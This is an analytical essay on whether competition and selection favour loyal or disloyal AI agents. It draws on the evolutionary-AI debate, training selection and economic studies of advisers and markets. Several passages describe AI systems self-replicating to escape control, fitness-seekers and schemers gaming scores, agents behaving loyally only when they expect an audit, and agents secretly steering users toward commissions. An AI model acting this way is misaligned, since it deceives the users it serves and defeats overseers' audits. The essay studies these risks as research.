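People might not be able to keep AI under control even if they breed it as farmers breed livestock. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which didn't make the animals better at escaping. But Müller and colleagues point out that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it evade control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that skill alone doesn't create a desire to escape. It is weaker evidence that people could contain a skilled agent that had acquired such a desire in some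 other way, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with a bank account and internet access can do much more.

### When control is imperfect

The biologists' most distinctive claim is that imperfect control over copying selects for AI systems that can evade that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, reports that they recommend centralised and complete human control over AI reproduction.

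Suppose a million agents are copying themselves without permission. In each round, a security program deletes 90% of them, and each survivor then makes three copies of itself, so their number falls by 60% a round. Ten other agents, slightly different, escape deletion half the time, so their number doubles each round. The total falls for seven rounds, to about 2,900, and the program seems to be working, but by round 20 there are more than 10 million agents, nearly all of the evasive kind.

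Control doesn't have to be perfect to prevent this. If the program also deleted more than three quarters of the evasive agents, both kinds would die out. The outcome depends on whether the program can keep the most evasive kind from reproducing fast enough to replace its losses, and whether even more evasive kinds appear before that one is gone. Complete control is a sensible goal if no one can predict how evasive the next variant will be, but the antibiotic analogy doesn't prove that partial control must fail.

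Centralised control is also difficult when anyone can download and modify a model. Müller and colleagues argue that even if developers select for docility, the companies and hobbyists who adapt their models may select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters. Boudry compares these people to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops without a central plan, and argues that their varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. Boudry's argument is plausible where people want different things, but most companies that deploy agents want revenue, so their separate choices could converge on agents that quietly favour whoever pays a commission.

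### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's objections as a commentary in July 2026. Boudry agrees that self-replicating AI would be dangerous and hard to eradicate if it escaped, but doubts that current techniques are bringing us close to that. Boudry expects that an escape would lead to a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping to hunt down the escaped AI.

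Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against irreversible harm. They also argue that breeders of complex AI can test only its behavior, and that these tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, an agent that betrays its user once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 tasks, but would betray its user about 100 times over a million tasks.

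As evidence that the danger is near, they cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting or exploited security flaws to copy themselves. They concede that these abilities didn't come from evolution. Escaped agents would evolve only if their descendants varied and some variants spread faster than others.

Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels and people died from the air pollution. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about timing.

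Boudry also denies that today's models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth's false markings spread because they fool predators, he argues, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools its users. But it might, because developers can use customers' ratings to train new models and to decide which existing ones to keep. If a model gets better ratings by hiding its mistakes, and developers train its successor on those ratings, deception affects which behaviour spreads.

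### Copying a ruthless rival's methods

Even if people lost control over which agents are selected, loyal agents might keep up by imitating their rivals. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The proof shows that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and both players can't win.

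Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources through AI systems that share their goals, and a system with other goals controls the remaining 1%. Suppose also that the people's systems can do whatever that system does to gain influence, and can later spend what they gain on what people want. People should then keep about 99% of the resources.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave reasons for doubt in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* Carlsmith separates arms races and similar contests that leave everyone worse off from failures of strategy-stealing, in which an agent can't match a rival by copying its strategy. Everyone in an arms race has a reason to agree to stop. Carlsmith illustrates the second problem with "locusts", agents that want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wants to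 use the galaxy for something can't do the same without destroying what it hoped to gain, and the locust has no reason to agree to a limit.

More ordinary values can also be a handicap. An agent may refuse to lie or steal, or may have to protect fragile human beings. It may spend resources to make sure its successors keep its values, or lose time thinking about whether a plan is right. People may also be harder to persuade of some values than others.

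How much it costs an agent to act on a value in the long run depends on whether the cost grows with its wealth. Suppose a loyal agent and its rival each start with $100 million and earn 10% a year, but the loyal agent spends $1 million a year to protect the people it serves. Relative to the rival's wealth, the loyal agent's wealth falls towards 90% and stays there. If protection instead costs 1% of its wealth every year, its share of their combined wealth falls towards zero. This decline is slow if the loyal agent starts with 99% of all resources. Its share would take about 457 years to fall to half, or about 44 years if protection cost 10% of its wealth every year.

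Agent A faces the second kind of cost. It can copy B's advertising and its fast links to sellers, but it can't keep the commissions that pay for them without becoming disloyal. Dutta and Radner's loyal manager has the same problem, because he can't build up a hoarder's reserves without withholding money from the owner. Strategy-stealing can still work if the principal agrees to it. For example, A's users might accept higher fees now for better service later, but only if they are patient and trust A to deliver. An agent that asks permission before large purchases can't match the speed of one that doesn't, unless its user gives up some control.

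Carlsmith proposes constraining competition, for example by preventing people from creating locust-like agents. This also frightens Carlsmith, because the power to suppress such agents could lead to tyranny or stagnation. There may also be no single most competitive type of agent. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, so which agents prevail can depend on the environment people create for them.

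### Aligned agents that compete

Christiano debated a related problem with the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch in 2021. Critch imagined companies that automate their management one after another, because those that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until people can no longer understand or stop what they are doing. They gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air. Critch argued that reforming one company wouldn't help much, because others would take its place.

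Christiano replied that the systems in this story are already misaligned, because systems that truly served the companies' owners would warn them of the danger, help them negotiate limits with other companies, and spend some of their wealth on keeping them alive. On this view, competition is dangerous mainly because it gives people a reason to use systems that won't do these things.

Christiano's reply is convincing for owners who are rich enough, since the cost of keeping a person alive doesn't have to rise with wealth. People who own nothing don't have this protection, because an agent can be perfectly loyal to its owner without helping anyone else. Owners with loyal agents also still need agreements with each other. If one of 100 equally affected owners pays $1 million to prevent $10 million of shared damage, that owner avoids only $100,000 of harm, so a loyal agent would advise against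 paying unless the others also contributed.

### Selection during training

The arguments so far concern competition between finished agents. In a 2025 essay, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied similar reasoning to training. During training, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Patterns of thought that lead to high scores therefore gain influence over what the model does.

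Several motives could produce the same high scores. A loyal model aims to help. A *fitness-seeker* aims for a high score, or for whatever else gets its behaviour selected. A *schemer* pursues a more distant goal, such as long-term power, and scores well because that helps it reach the goal. A model might also have no overall aim, only a mix of habits that happen to score well.

If the scoring contains mistakes, a fitness-seeker can do better than a loyal model. Suppose a developer scores shopping agents by customer ratings, and an agent buys a phonograph for $350, then discovers it could have paid $300. A loyal agent tells the user and gets three stars, while a fitness-seeker keeps quiet and gets five. If the developer starts comparing every purchase with other sellers' prices, the fitness-seeker will look for the $300 offer and report it honestly. It will appear loyal for as long as it expects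 someone to check, so if it recognises every audit, audits can't distinguish it from a loyal agent, however many it passes.

This answers one of Boudry and Friederich's objections, that deception can't explain where an AI's selfishness came from because an AI would hide selfish motives from its breeders only if it already had some. Scoring can reward the pursuit of high scores directly, even in a model that starts with no selfish motives. This doesn't take many generations of products, because one training run can include thousands of adjustments. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive. The Redwood argument is compatible with that observation, since it concerns what such selection does to a model's motives.

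The argument doesn't show that fitness-seekers are likely. When several motives score equally well, the scores can't determine which one a model acquires. The motive may depend on what the model learned from human writing before anyone began scoring it. Fitness-seekers may also be easier to detect than schemers, because a fitness-seeker will cheat on an ordinary task if cheating improves its score, while a schemer may behave well for years.

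### What would test the premises

Everyone in these debates agrees that selection can produce selfish agents under some conditions. They disagree about how AI developers, customers and agents behave, which researchers could test.

| Premise | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Disloyal agents spread faster | Compare the growth of similar services that do and don't take hidden commissions |
| New models inherit disloyalty | Train a model on a disloyal agent's work and ratings, then measure how disloyal it is |
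| People control copying | Search for running copies that no person or company authorised |
| Imperfect checks select for evasion | Apply one check for many rounds, then examine the survivors with a different one |
| Agents are loyal only when watched | Compare purchases that agents expect someone to audit with purchases they don't |

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but argue that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose that risk assessments examine whether the whole system around a model, not just the model, has become capable of evolving.

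The outcome depends on numbers that conceptual arguments can't provide. In the retraining example, disloyal agents had a 10% advantage, and they gradually disappeared if developers corrected more than about 9% of the disloyal copies each year. Below that rate, some disloyal agents remained permanently. Knowing that people act as breeders doesn't tell us whether they correct enough copies to eliminate disloyal agents.

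The speed of selection is just as uncertain. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. But if a generation means a new commercial model, there may be only about four a year. Suppose disloyal agents start as half the population, and the ratio of disloyal to loyal agents grows by 1% each generation. At four generations a year, disloyal agents would make up about 60% of the population after a decade. If agents copied themselves every minute, they would reach 99% in less than eight hours.

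## Models of customers choosing among AI agents they cannot fully check

People who choose among AI agents often can't tell which ones are loyal, which makes it hard to select for loyalty. Models of how customers choose reach very different conclusions depending on how much customers can find out. The most favourable model is in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, where Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that a user who consults several disloyal agents can do nearly as well as with one loyal agent, if the agents are biased in different directions.

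### When biases cancel out

Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each system favours better treatments but also its own company's drugs, so none is loyal to the doctor. If every drug company has a system, and each drug has only one maker, these biases cancel out and the average of the systems' goals matches the doctor's own.

In general, let $u(a,y)$ be the value to the user of action $a$ when the state of the world is $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be its value to agent $i$. The theorem requires weights $w_i$, none negative and adding up to one, and a constant $c$ such that

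$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action and state. In words, some weighted mix of the agents' goals must come within $\varepsilon$ of the user's.

For example, suppose a user can buy a phonograph from one of two makers, North and South, and can add a warranty. Three agents each care about saving the user money, but each also has one bias about the maker and another about the warranty. The table shows the size of each bias as the amount of the user's money the agent would give up to follow it. A minus sign means a bias towards South or against the warranty.

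| Agent | Bias towards North | Bias towards the warranty | The same, if every warranty earns a $30 commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| 2 | −$10 | $20 | $50 |
| 3 | −$20 | −$20 | $10 |
| Average | $0 | $0 | $30 |

On a graph with the two biases as axes, the user is at the origin and each agent is a point. Mixing the agents in different proportions can produce any point in the triangle they form. Without the commission, the origin is inside the triangle, and an equal mix of the agents falls exactly at the origin.

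To prove this, suppose the user is doing worse than they would with a loyal agent. Any of the three agents could switch to giving the loyal agent's advice, and the user would make the same purchase whichever one switched. The agents' average gain from the switch equals the user's gain, which is positive, so at least one agent is better off switching and the bad advice can't last. If the match between the mix and the user is imperfect, the user loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with having a loyal agent.

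Advice from advisers with different biases isn't enough if the advisers don't compete. In another of the paper's examples, a judge wants correct verdicts, a prosecutor wants convictions and a defence lawyer wants acquittals. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. If the lawyers ignore each other, the prosecutor calls everyone guilty, while the defence lawyer vouches for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. The judge hears both and still gets only two thirds of verdicts right, which is no better than convicting everyone. If they instead respond to each other, the prosecutor gains by exposing the guilty defendants the defence is protecting, and the judge learns the truth.

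Collina and colleagues tested the condition by rewording one prompt 100 times and treating each version as a differently biased agent. For film ratings, the best weighted mix of versions had about 71% less squared error than the best single version, measured against average human ratings. The reduction was 52% for moral judgements, but in that test a language model also stood in for the human. In simulated contests among up to six agents, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second agent usually helped considerably.

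### When agents share a bias

In the film test, a simple average of the 100 versions did worse than the best single one, so their errors didn't cancel out. Collina and colleagues show that a large enough group of agents will probably satisfy the condition if each agent's goals equal the user's plus independent errors that average zero. By their formula, with ten possible actions and ten states, 415 such agents are enough to give a 95% chance of a mix within 0.1 of the user's goals on a scale from 0 to 1. But adding agents can't remove an error they all share.

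Suppose every warranty now earns the agent's company $30, as in the last column of the table. All three agents overvalue the warranty, so every mix of them does too. Warranties are usually worth buying, but this one is worth $5 less than it costs, which the agents know and the user doesn't. If all three recommend it, none of them gains by switching to honest advice. Even agent 3 would give up a $10 benefit to save the user only $5. If the warranty cost the user $15 too much, agent 3 would gain by warning the user, so competition in this example exposes the worst deals but not the smaller overcharges.

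The closest mix, 40% agent 1 and 60% agent 3, is neutral between North and South but overvalues the warranty by $18. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the user's average loss is at most $18.

Real shopping agents probably have both kinds of bias. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when their system prompts favoured the sponsor. If each company has a different sponsor, a user who consults several agents is in the doctor's position. But sponsors have to recover what they pay, and in Wu's test the sponsored flights cost about twice as much as the alternatives. Every agent that depends on commissions could therefore share a bias towards making users spend more.

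Biases that buying agents share can also distort prices for everyone. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that prices in a large market still reflect what people want if the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero, but may not if the agents systematically favour certain marketplaces.

The theorem also assumes that the user knows how each agent behaves. In one version, the user works out how well they would do with each agent and then hires the best. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their user makes the best possible use of the agents and draws correct conclusions from their reports. Such a user would have little trouble choosing a loyal agent if one were available.

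### Services that customers can't judge

Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* gives another version of the phonograph purchase, in which the agent pays a favoured seller $450 for an item that was available at $425. The user can judge the item but not the agent's search for it.

Economists call goods and services *credence goods* when buyers can't judge their quality even after using them. Car repairs are a standard example, because the driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Customers can leave a restaurant that serves bad food, but a driver who doesn't know that a part was unnecessary has no reason to change garages.

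Honest sellers lose business in such markets too. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, a 2025 paper on credence goods, had language models play both experts and customers. In one version, customers could check which treatment they received but not which one they needed. The model customers never hired an expert because they expected a 50% chance of inadequate treatment, although one type of expert would have treated them honestly. Competition did not appear to make the experts more honest. Their honesty depended mainly on the goal in their prompts.

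### Commissions

In 2012, the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani modelled sellers who compete for an adviser's recommendation by paying commissions. The adviser cares about the money and, to some extent, about giving suitable advice. If two equally efficient sellers pay the same commission, the adviser has no reason to favour either and gives sound advice, though customers still pay for the commissions through higher prices. A seller with lower costs can afford a higher commission, so the adviser recommends it too often. Customers who understand the adviser's incentives can allow for them, but those who believe the advice is unbiased pay too much.

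Competition among the advisers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it costs a company $10 to run an agent for one purchase, so a loyal agent charges $10. The seller in the $450 example charges $25 more than the cheaper seller and passes $20 of that to the agent's company. If several companies take such payments, competition forces them to pass the money on to users, who end up receiving $10 per purchase for using their agents. A user who switches from the loyal agent sees the $20 gain on the fee but not the $25 loss on the purchase. The loyal company would lose $20 on every purchase if it matched the offer.

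In this example, competition returns most of the commission to users, but the disloyal agents still drive out the loyal one. The user's net loss is the $5 that the seller keeps.

### Hidden charges

A loyal company can fail to win customers by advertising what its rivals are doing, for reasons Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained in 2006. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and hotels can make another $40 from each of the half of guests who don't think about the price of extras until they arrive. The other half avoid the extras, at a cost of $10 in inconvenience. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, because hotels make an average of $20 per guest on extras. Unwary guests pay $120 in total, while careful guests pay the equivalent of $90.

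An honest hotel would have to charge $100. If it paid to advertise its rivals' hidden charges, the unwary guests would learn to avoid the extras and would then prefer the rivals' rooms at $90. Exposing the charges would work if they were harder to avoid. If avoiding them cost guests $30, the rivals' rooms would effectively cost $110, and informed guests would choose the honest hotel.

Users can easily avoid some steering by AI models at present. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated Wu's test with four short requests that users could add to their prompts. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Suppose an honest agent costs $10 a month and a free one steers unwary users into overpaying by $15. People who learn about the steering may keep the free agent and add the request,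 in which case the honest agent's company gains nothing by telling them. If the free agent's company trained it to ignore such requests, exposing the steering would become more profitable for the honest agent's company.

By contrast, users can decide for themselves whether to accept advertisements they can see, since they know what they give up and what they get in return. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT can show sponsored items below its answers on its cheaper plans. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI launched these advertisements, users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages.

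Loyal agents could also protect people from other companies' hidden charges. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to help consumers who choose the wrong phone contract because they misjudge how much they will use it. But they also expect firms to respond by obscuring prices in more elaborate ways. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) similarly notes that when AI buyers compare subscriptions, sellers choose their prices and descriptions with the buyers' methods in mind. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) adds that the biases of AI agents are unusually uniform. If agents tend to choose whatever appears first, a platform and its sellers can each learn by trial and error to profit from this. The agents then serve them instead of the customer, without any bribe or any agreement between the platform and sellers.

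### When repeat custom makes loyalty pay

The best reason for optimism is that a company that cheats may lose customers. In 1981 Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that if the profit from future sales is worth more than the gain from cheating, firms will deliver quality that buyers can't check in advance.

Let $B$ be the extra gain from betraying a customer once, and $q$ the chance that the customer finds out and leaves. Let $m$ be the profit on each purchase when the agent is loyal. Suppose the customer makes one purchase a month, and each dollar of next month's expected profit is worth $\delta$ dollars today, which allows for interest and for customers who leave for other reasons. Loyalty pays if

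$$B < q\,\frac{\delta\, m}{1-\delta}.$$

If $m$ is $2 and $\delta$ is 0.98, the customer's future purchases are worth $98 to the company. With a commission of $20, loyalty pays only if the chance of detection is more than about 20%. If the chance is 5%, taking the commission costs the company an expected $4.90 in future profit, so it does better to take the $20.

A higher profit per purchase makes the customer more valuable and can compensate for weak detection.

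| Chance that the customer finds out and leaves | Profit per purchase needed for loyalty to pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.41 |
| 20% | $2.04 |
| 5% | $8.16 |
| 1% | $40.82 |

Klein and Leffler concluded that customers have to pay more than the service costs, because a firm that makes no profit on a customer loses nothing when that customer leaves. If disloyalty has a 1% chance of being detected, this premium is larger than the $25 a disloyal agent would cost the user, so the user is better off not paying it.

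Detection may well be rare. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book with a search engine or a chatbot. When chatbots promoted a randomly chosen fifth of the books, 61% of their users picked a promoted one, compared with 22% with ordinary search placement. Most people didn't notice the promotion, and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, people detected the promotion less than 10% of the time.

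Price competition could make this worse. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to have little pricing power because software costs almost nothing to copy, and suggest that many will be free and supported by advertising. In the formula, a free agent earns no profit from its users' loyalty unless the company benefits from the advertising while the agent stays loyal. Prices could stay higher if performance depends on how much computing the agent uses, since people would then pay more when the stakes were high.

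### Shared evidence and disposable names

The formula assumes that each customer learns only from their own experience. If customers share what they find, loyalty becomes much more profitable. Suppose an agent serves 10,000 users who each make one purchase a month, and it earns $20 from each purchase by overcharging. Each user has a 0.1% chance of finding out. If only those who find out leave, the company takes $200,000 in the first month and loses future profit worth about $980. If any discovery would become public and make every user leave, the company will almost certainly lose future profit worth about $980,000.

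Customers can learn more from catching a dishonest AI agent than from catching a dishonest human broker, whose behavior is weak evidence about their colleagues. Copies of an agent usually share the same model and prompt, so evidence against one copy also counts against the others. The company can weaken this effect by having the agent steer only users who seem unlikely to check.

A company can also abandon a bad name. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can exploit its reputation in a single betrayal and then start again under a new identity. If a new identity costs the company $5 per customer and it soon recovers 80% of the $98 in future profit, being caught costs it only about $25 per customer, and loyalty is more profitable only if the chance of detection is above 81%. Gatta and colleagues point out that a good reputation increases temptation,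 because people trust the agent with larger sums.

They consider requiring agents to post a deposit that they lose if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, a deposit of slightly more than $302 per customer would make loyalty the more profitable choice in the original example. But the deposit ties up money that an honest company could use elsewhere. Hadfield and Koh suggest registering agents to a legally accountable person or company, which would make it harder to discard a bad record. They note that the infrastructure for this is missing, and that agents might be able to erase or falsify existing records.

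### Undisclosed principals

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims influence an agent without the user's knowledge. They expect advertisers to move money from websites to AI development as agents replace people as the readers of web pages. Users with technical skill can limit this influence by customising their own agents, while others have to take what companies offer.

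Developers can train models with secret loyalties that are very hard to detect, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

Shahidi and colleagues expect users to want agents that are capable, know their preferences and are faithful, but they are less sure how much people will pay for this. They compare agents that users bring to a platform with agents that the platform provides. A user's own agent can compare offers across shops. The platform's agent has better access to the platform's data and is easier to set up, but it may steer users or ignore offers elsewhere. Platforms can also restrict outside agents. A user might then knowingly choose the less loyal agent because the loyal one can't complete the purchase.

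Loyalty to the customer who pays can also harm other people. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a developer could sell competing shops pricing agents that keep all their prices high. The shops would be satisfied and recommend the agents to others, while shoppers would pay more.

### Competing on what customers can see

Customers can reward only the loyalty they can observe, and a disloyal agent can use its hidden income to look more loyal than a loyal one. Suppose a loyal agent saves its customer $5 on a popular phone, whose price everyone knows. A disloyal agent overpays by $25 for an obscure phonograph, collects $20 from the seller, and uses half of that to take another $10 off the phone. The customer sees savings of $15 from the disloyal agent and $5 from the loyal one. A disloyal agent can also win customers over with other things they can see, such as speed or flattery.

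One remedy is to make more of the agent's work visible. In the example with a $2 profit per purchase, loyalty is more profitable if the user has a second agent check one purchase in four. This assumes that the check finds any cheaper offer and that the user leaves when it does. If each check costs 50 cents, checking costs an average of about 13 cents per purchase.

A rival company might offer such checks for free to win customers. Gabaix and Laibson's honest hotel had no such incentive, because its rivals' guests could avoid the extras without changing hotels. A user whose agent hides cheaper offers, however, may be able to avoid the loss only by switching agents. But if the rival takes commissions from the same sellers, it also has little reason to mention the $425 offer.

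## Records of human markets: do disloyal or reckless agents get driven out?

About one in thirteen financial advisers in the United States has a record of misconduct, and most advisers who offend are still in the industry a year later. Customers can check these records, so if informed customers drive out disloyal agents in any market, they should do so in this one. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, runs a free website called BrokerCheck that lists each adviser's past jobs, customer disputes and penalties.

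### Financial advisers who offend and stay

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted six of FINRA's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including disputes that ended with a payment to the customer, final regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations. About 0.6% of advisers receive a new misconduct disclosure in a given year, and the median settlement is $40,000.

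Bad luck can't explain the pattern, because 27% of registered advisers with a record have more than one entry, and chance alone would produce about 2%. An adviser with a record is five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Some entries may reflect carelessness rather than disloyalty, since a quarter of disputes concern "unsuitable" investments. But the results look similar when Egan and colleagues count only clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised trading.

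Firms punish misconduct quite severely, but other firms undo part of the punishment by hiring the offenders.

| One year later | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| At the same firm | 52% | 81% |
| At another firm in the industry | 21% | 10% |
| Out of the industry | 27% | 9% |

Advisers who commit misconduct and change firms go to smaller firms than colleagues who leave the same firm at the same time. Their new firms pay about $15,000 a year less and employ more people with misconduct records. Firms with a lot of misconduct are also less likely to dismiss someone for a new offence. In 2015, almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

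Egan and colleagues suggest that these firms survive because many customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct is more common at firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties with more retired people, fewer graduates and higher incomes. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that some firms specialise in customers who don't check the records, while others use a clean reputation to attract more careful customers.

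Honest advisers add to this separation when they resign. Gelman and Shoham (2026), in *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, studied American advisers from 2004 to 2019. Advisers with clean records had a 17.8% chance of leaving after misconduct at their firm and a 15.3% chance otherwise, while those with misconduct records were about as likely to leave either way. Honest advisers who left tended to move to firms with less misconduct. This protects their reputations and helps clients who know how to choose a firm, but it leaves other clients with a worse selection of advisers.

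Publicity seems to have some effect. After the 2016 paper named the 20 firms with the highest misconduct rates, their share of advisers with records fell from about 12.3% to 11%, Egan said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024). The share hardly changed at the next 20 firms, which the paper hadn't named. The worst firms might have improved slightly anyway, because an extreme rate is often partly due to chance. They may also have improved by passing their offenders on to other firms. Egan, Matvos and Seru still put the national share at about one adviser in fifteen in *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (2024), the update that Egan was discussing.

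*Career Incentives, Risk-Taking, and Sorting Dynamics* (Honda, 2025) matched FINRA's data with the rankings of top advisers in *Barron's*, a financial newspaper. Before they reached the rankings, future top advisers were about 2.5 times as likely as comparable colleagues to have a customer dispute that ended in a settlement. They were also less than half as likely as other advisers to leave their firm after a disclosure, so firms evidently tolerate more from people who bring in a lot of money. This doesn't prove that disloyalty helped them, because successful advisers manage larger portfolios, which gives an unhappy client more to sue over.

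### Estate agents and their clients' homes

Misconduct records leave out disloyalty that breaks no rule. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson (2008) measured it among estate agents by comparing about 3,300 sales of agents' own homes with nearly 100,000 other home sales in the suburbs of Chicago. After allowing for the features of each house, they found that agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

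On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. After sharing the commission with the buyer's agent and both firms, an agent who keeps 1.5% of the price would earn only about $170 more by holding out for it. Another week and a half of viewings and phone calls may cost the agent more than that, so the agent does better to recommend the first decent offer.

Agents might also get higher prices for their own homes because those homes are nicer in ways the data don't capture, or because agents follow good advice that their clients ignore. But Levitt and Syverson found a larger gap on streets where the houses differ more, which makes it harder for an ordinary seller to judge an offer. One would expect this if agents exploit what their clients don't know.

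*Et Tu, Agent?* (Barry, Fried and Hatfield, 2025) later found nationwide evidence that buyers' agents steer clients away from homes that offer the agent a low commission, although the law requires agents to serve their clients' interests. The paper suggests that agents may do this by not forwarding those listings. If so, the buyer never learns what the agent left out, just as the user never hears of the $300 phonograph.

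Some agents act for both sides of a sale, as the solicitors did in DeMott's English case. Zillow, a property website with a commercial interest in how homes are listed, studied more than 15 million sales from 2023 to 2025. The same agent represented buyer and seller in 4.7% of the sales analysed (Real Estate News, 2026), and Zillow estimated that this cost sellers $1.49 billion. Two outsiders who reviewed the findings for RISMedia (2026) agreed with their direction but weren't certain of the numbers.

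Competition among estate agents doesn't select strongly for skill, either. Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2020) examined 10.4 million listings and found that homes listed by inexperienced agents were less likely to sell, especially during the housing bust. Inexperienced agents still have a large share of the market, which they attribute to low barriers to entry and fixed commission rates. If a novice and an expert charge the same percentage, sellers can't tell them apart by their fees.

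### Disloyal advice and mistaken advice

Advisers can give bad advice without being disloyal. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to pose as clients of financial advisers, with different portfolios. Some played clients whose mistake suited the adviser, such as chasing funds that had recently done well, which generates trades and fees. Others played clients whose mistake didn't benefit the adviser, such as holding too much of an employer's shares. Some brought a sensible portfolio of cheap index funds, which would earn the adviser little.

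The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. In a statement to Congress, Schoar suggested that poorly informed customers might make it hard for honest advisers to compete, because rivals can lure those customers with exaggerated claims. The audit shows what advisers recommended, mostly in first meetings in one city. It doesn't show which advisers gained clients as a result, so it doesn't test whether honest advisers lose business to these rivals.

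It also can't show whether the advisers believed what they said. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero tested this in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021) by looking at how Canadian advisers invested their own money. The data cover 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two large firms from 1999 to 2013, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, which summarises a 2017 draft of the paper.

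Most advisers made the same mistakes with their own savings. They traded often, chased returns, diversified too little and preferred expensive funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues estimate that the advisers' returns after fees were about −3% a year, similar to their clients'. Advisers kept investing this way after leaving the industry, so they weren't buying bad funds just to convince clients. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), did find some trades that served only the adviser. But differences in advisers' beliefs explained most of the variation in how much they earned from clients.

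Competition can produce the effects of disloyalty without any disloyal agents. A firm that lives on fees doesn't need to hire cheats if it can hire people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. Such people lose money on their own portfolios, so they would tend to be driven out if they lived on their investments. But they earn their living from clients' fees, so competition for clients may still favour them.

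An AI company that keeps whichever version of its investment agent brings in the most revenue could get the same result by accident. That version may overrate expensive funds, perhaps because its training data included a lot of fund advertising. An auditor would find no plan to cheat customers in its reasoning, but comparing its recommendations with cheap index funds would reveal the problem whatever the motive.

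### What firms survive on

In earlier studies, economists found that productive firms tend to displace unproductive ones, but most of these studies measured productivity in revenue because they had no data on individual firms' prices. By that measure, a firm that charges more looks more productive even if it is no better at making anything. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily show that markets favor agents that do their jobs well.

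In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) separated efficiency from profit by studying American plants that made simple products such as concrete, bread and gasoline. Census records for these plants give quantities as well as revenue. Suppose two bakeries each spend $80 on ingredients and labour. One makes 110 loaves and sells them for 90 cents each. The other makes 100 loaves and sells them for $1.10 each, because it is next to a busy station. The first bakery is more efficient, but it makes a profit of $19 while the second makes $30.

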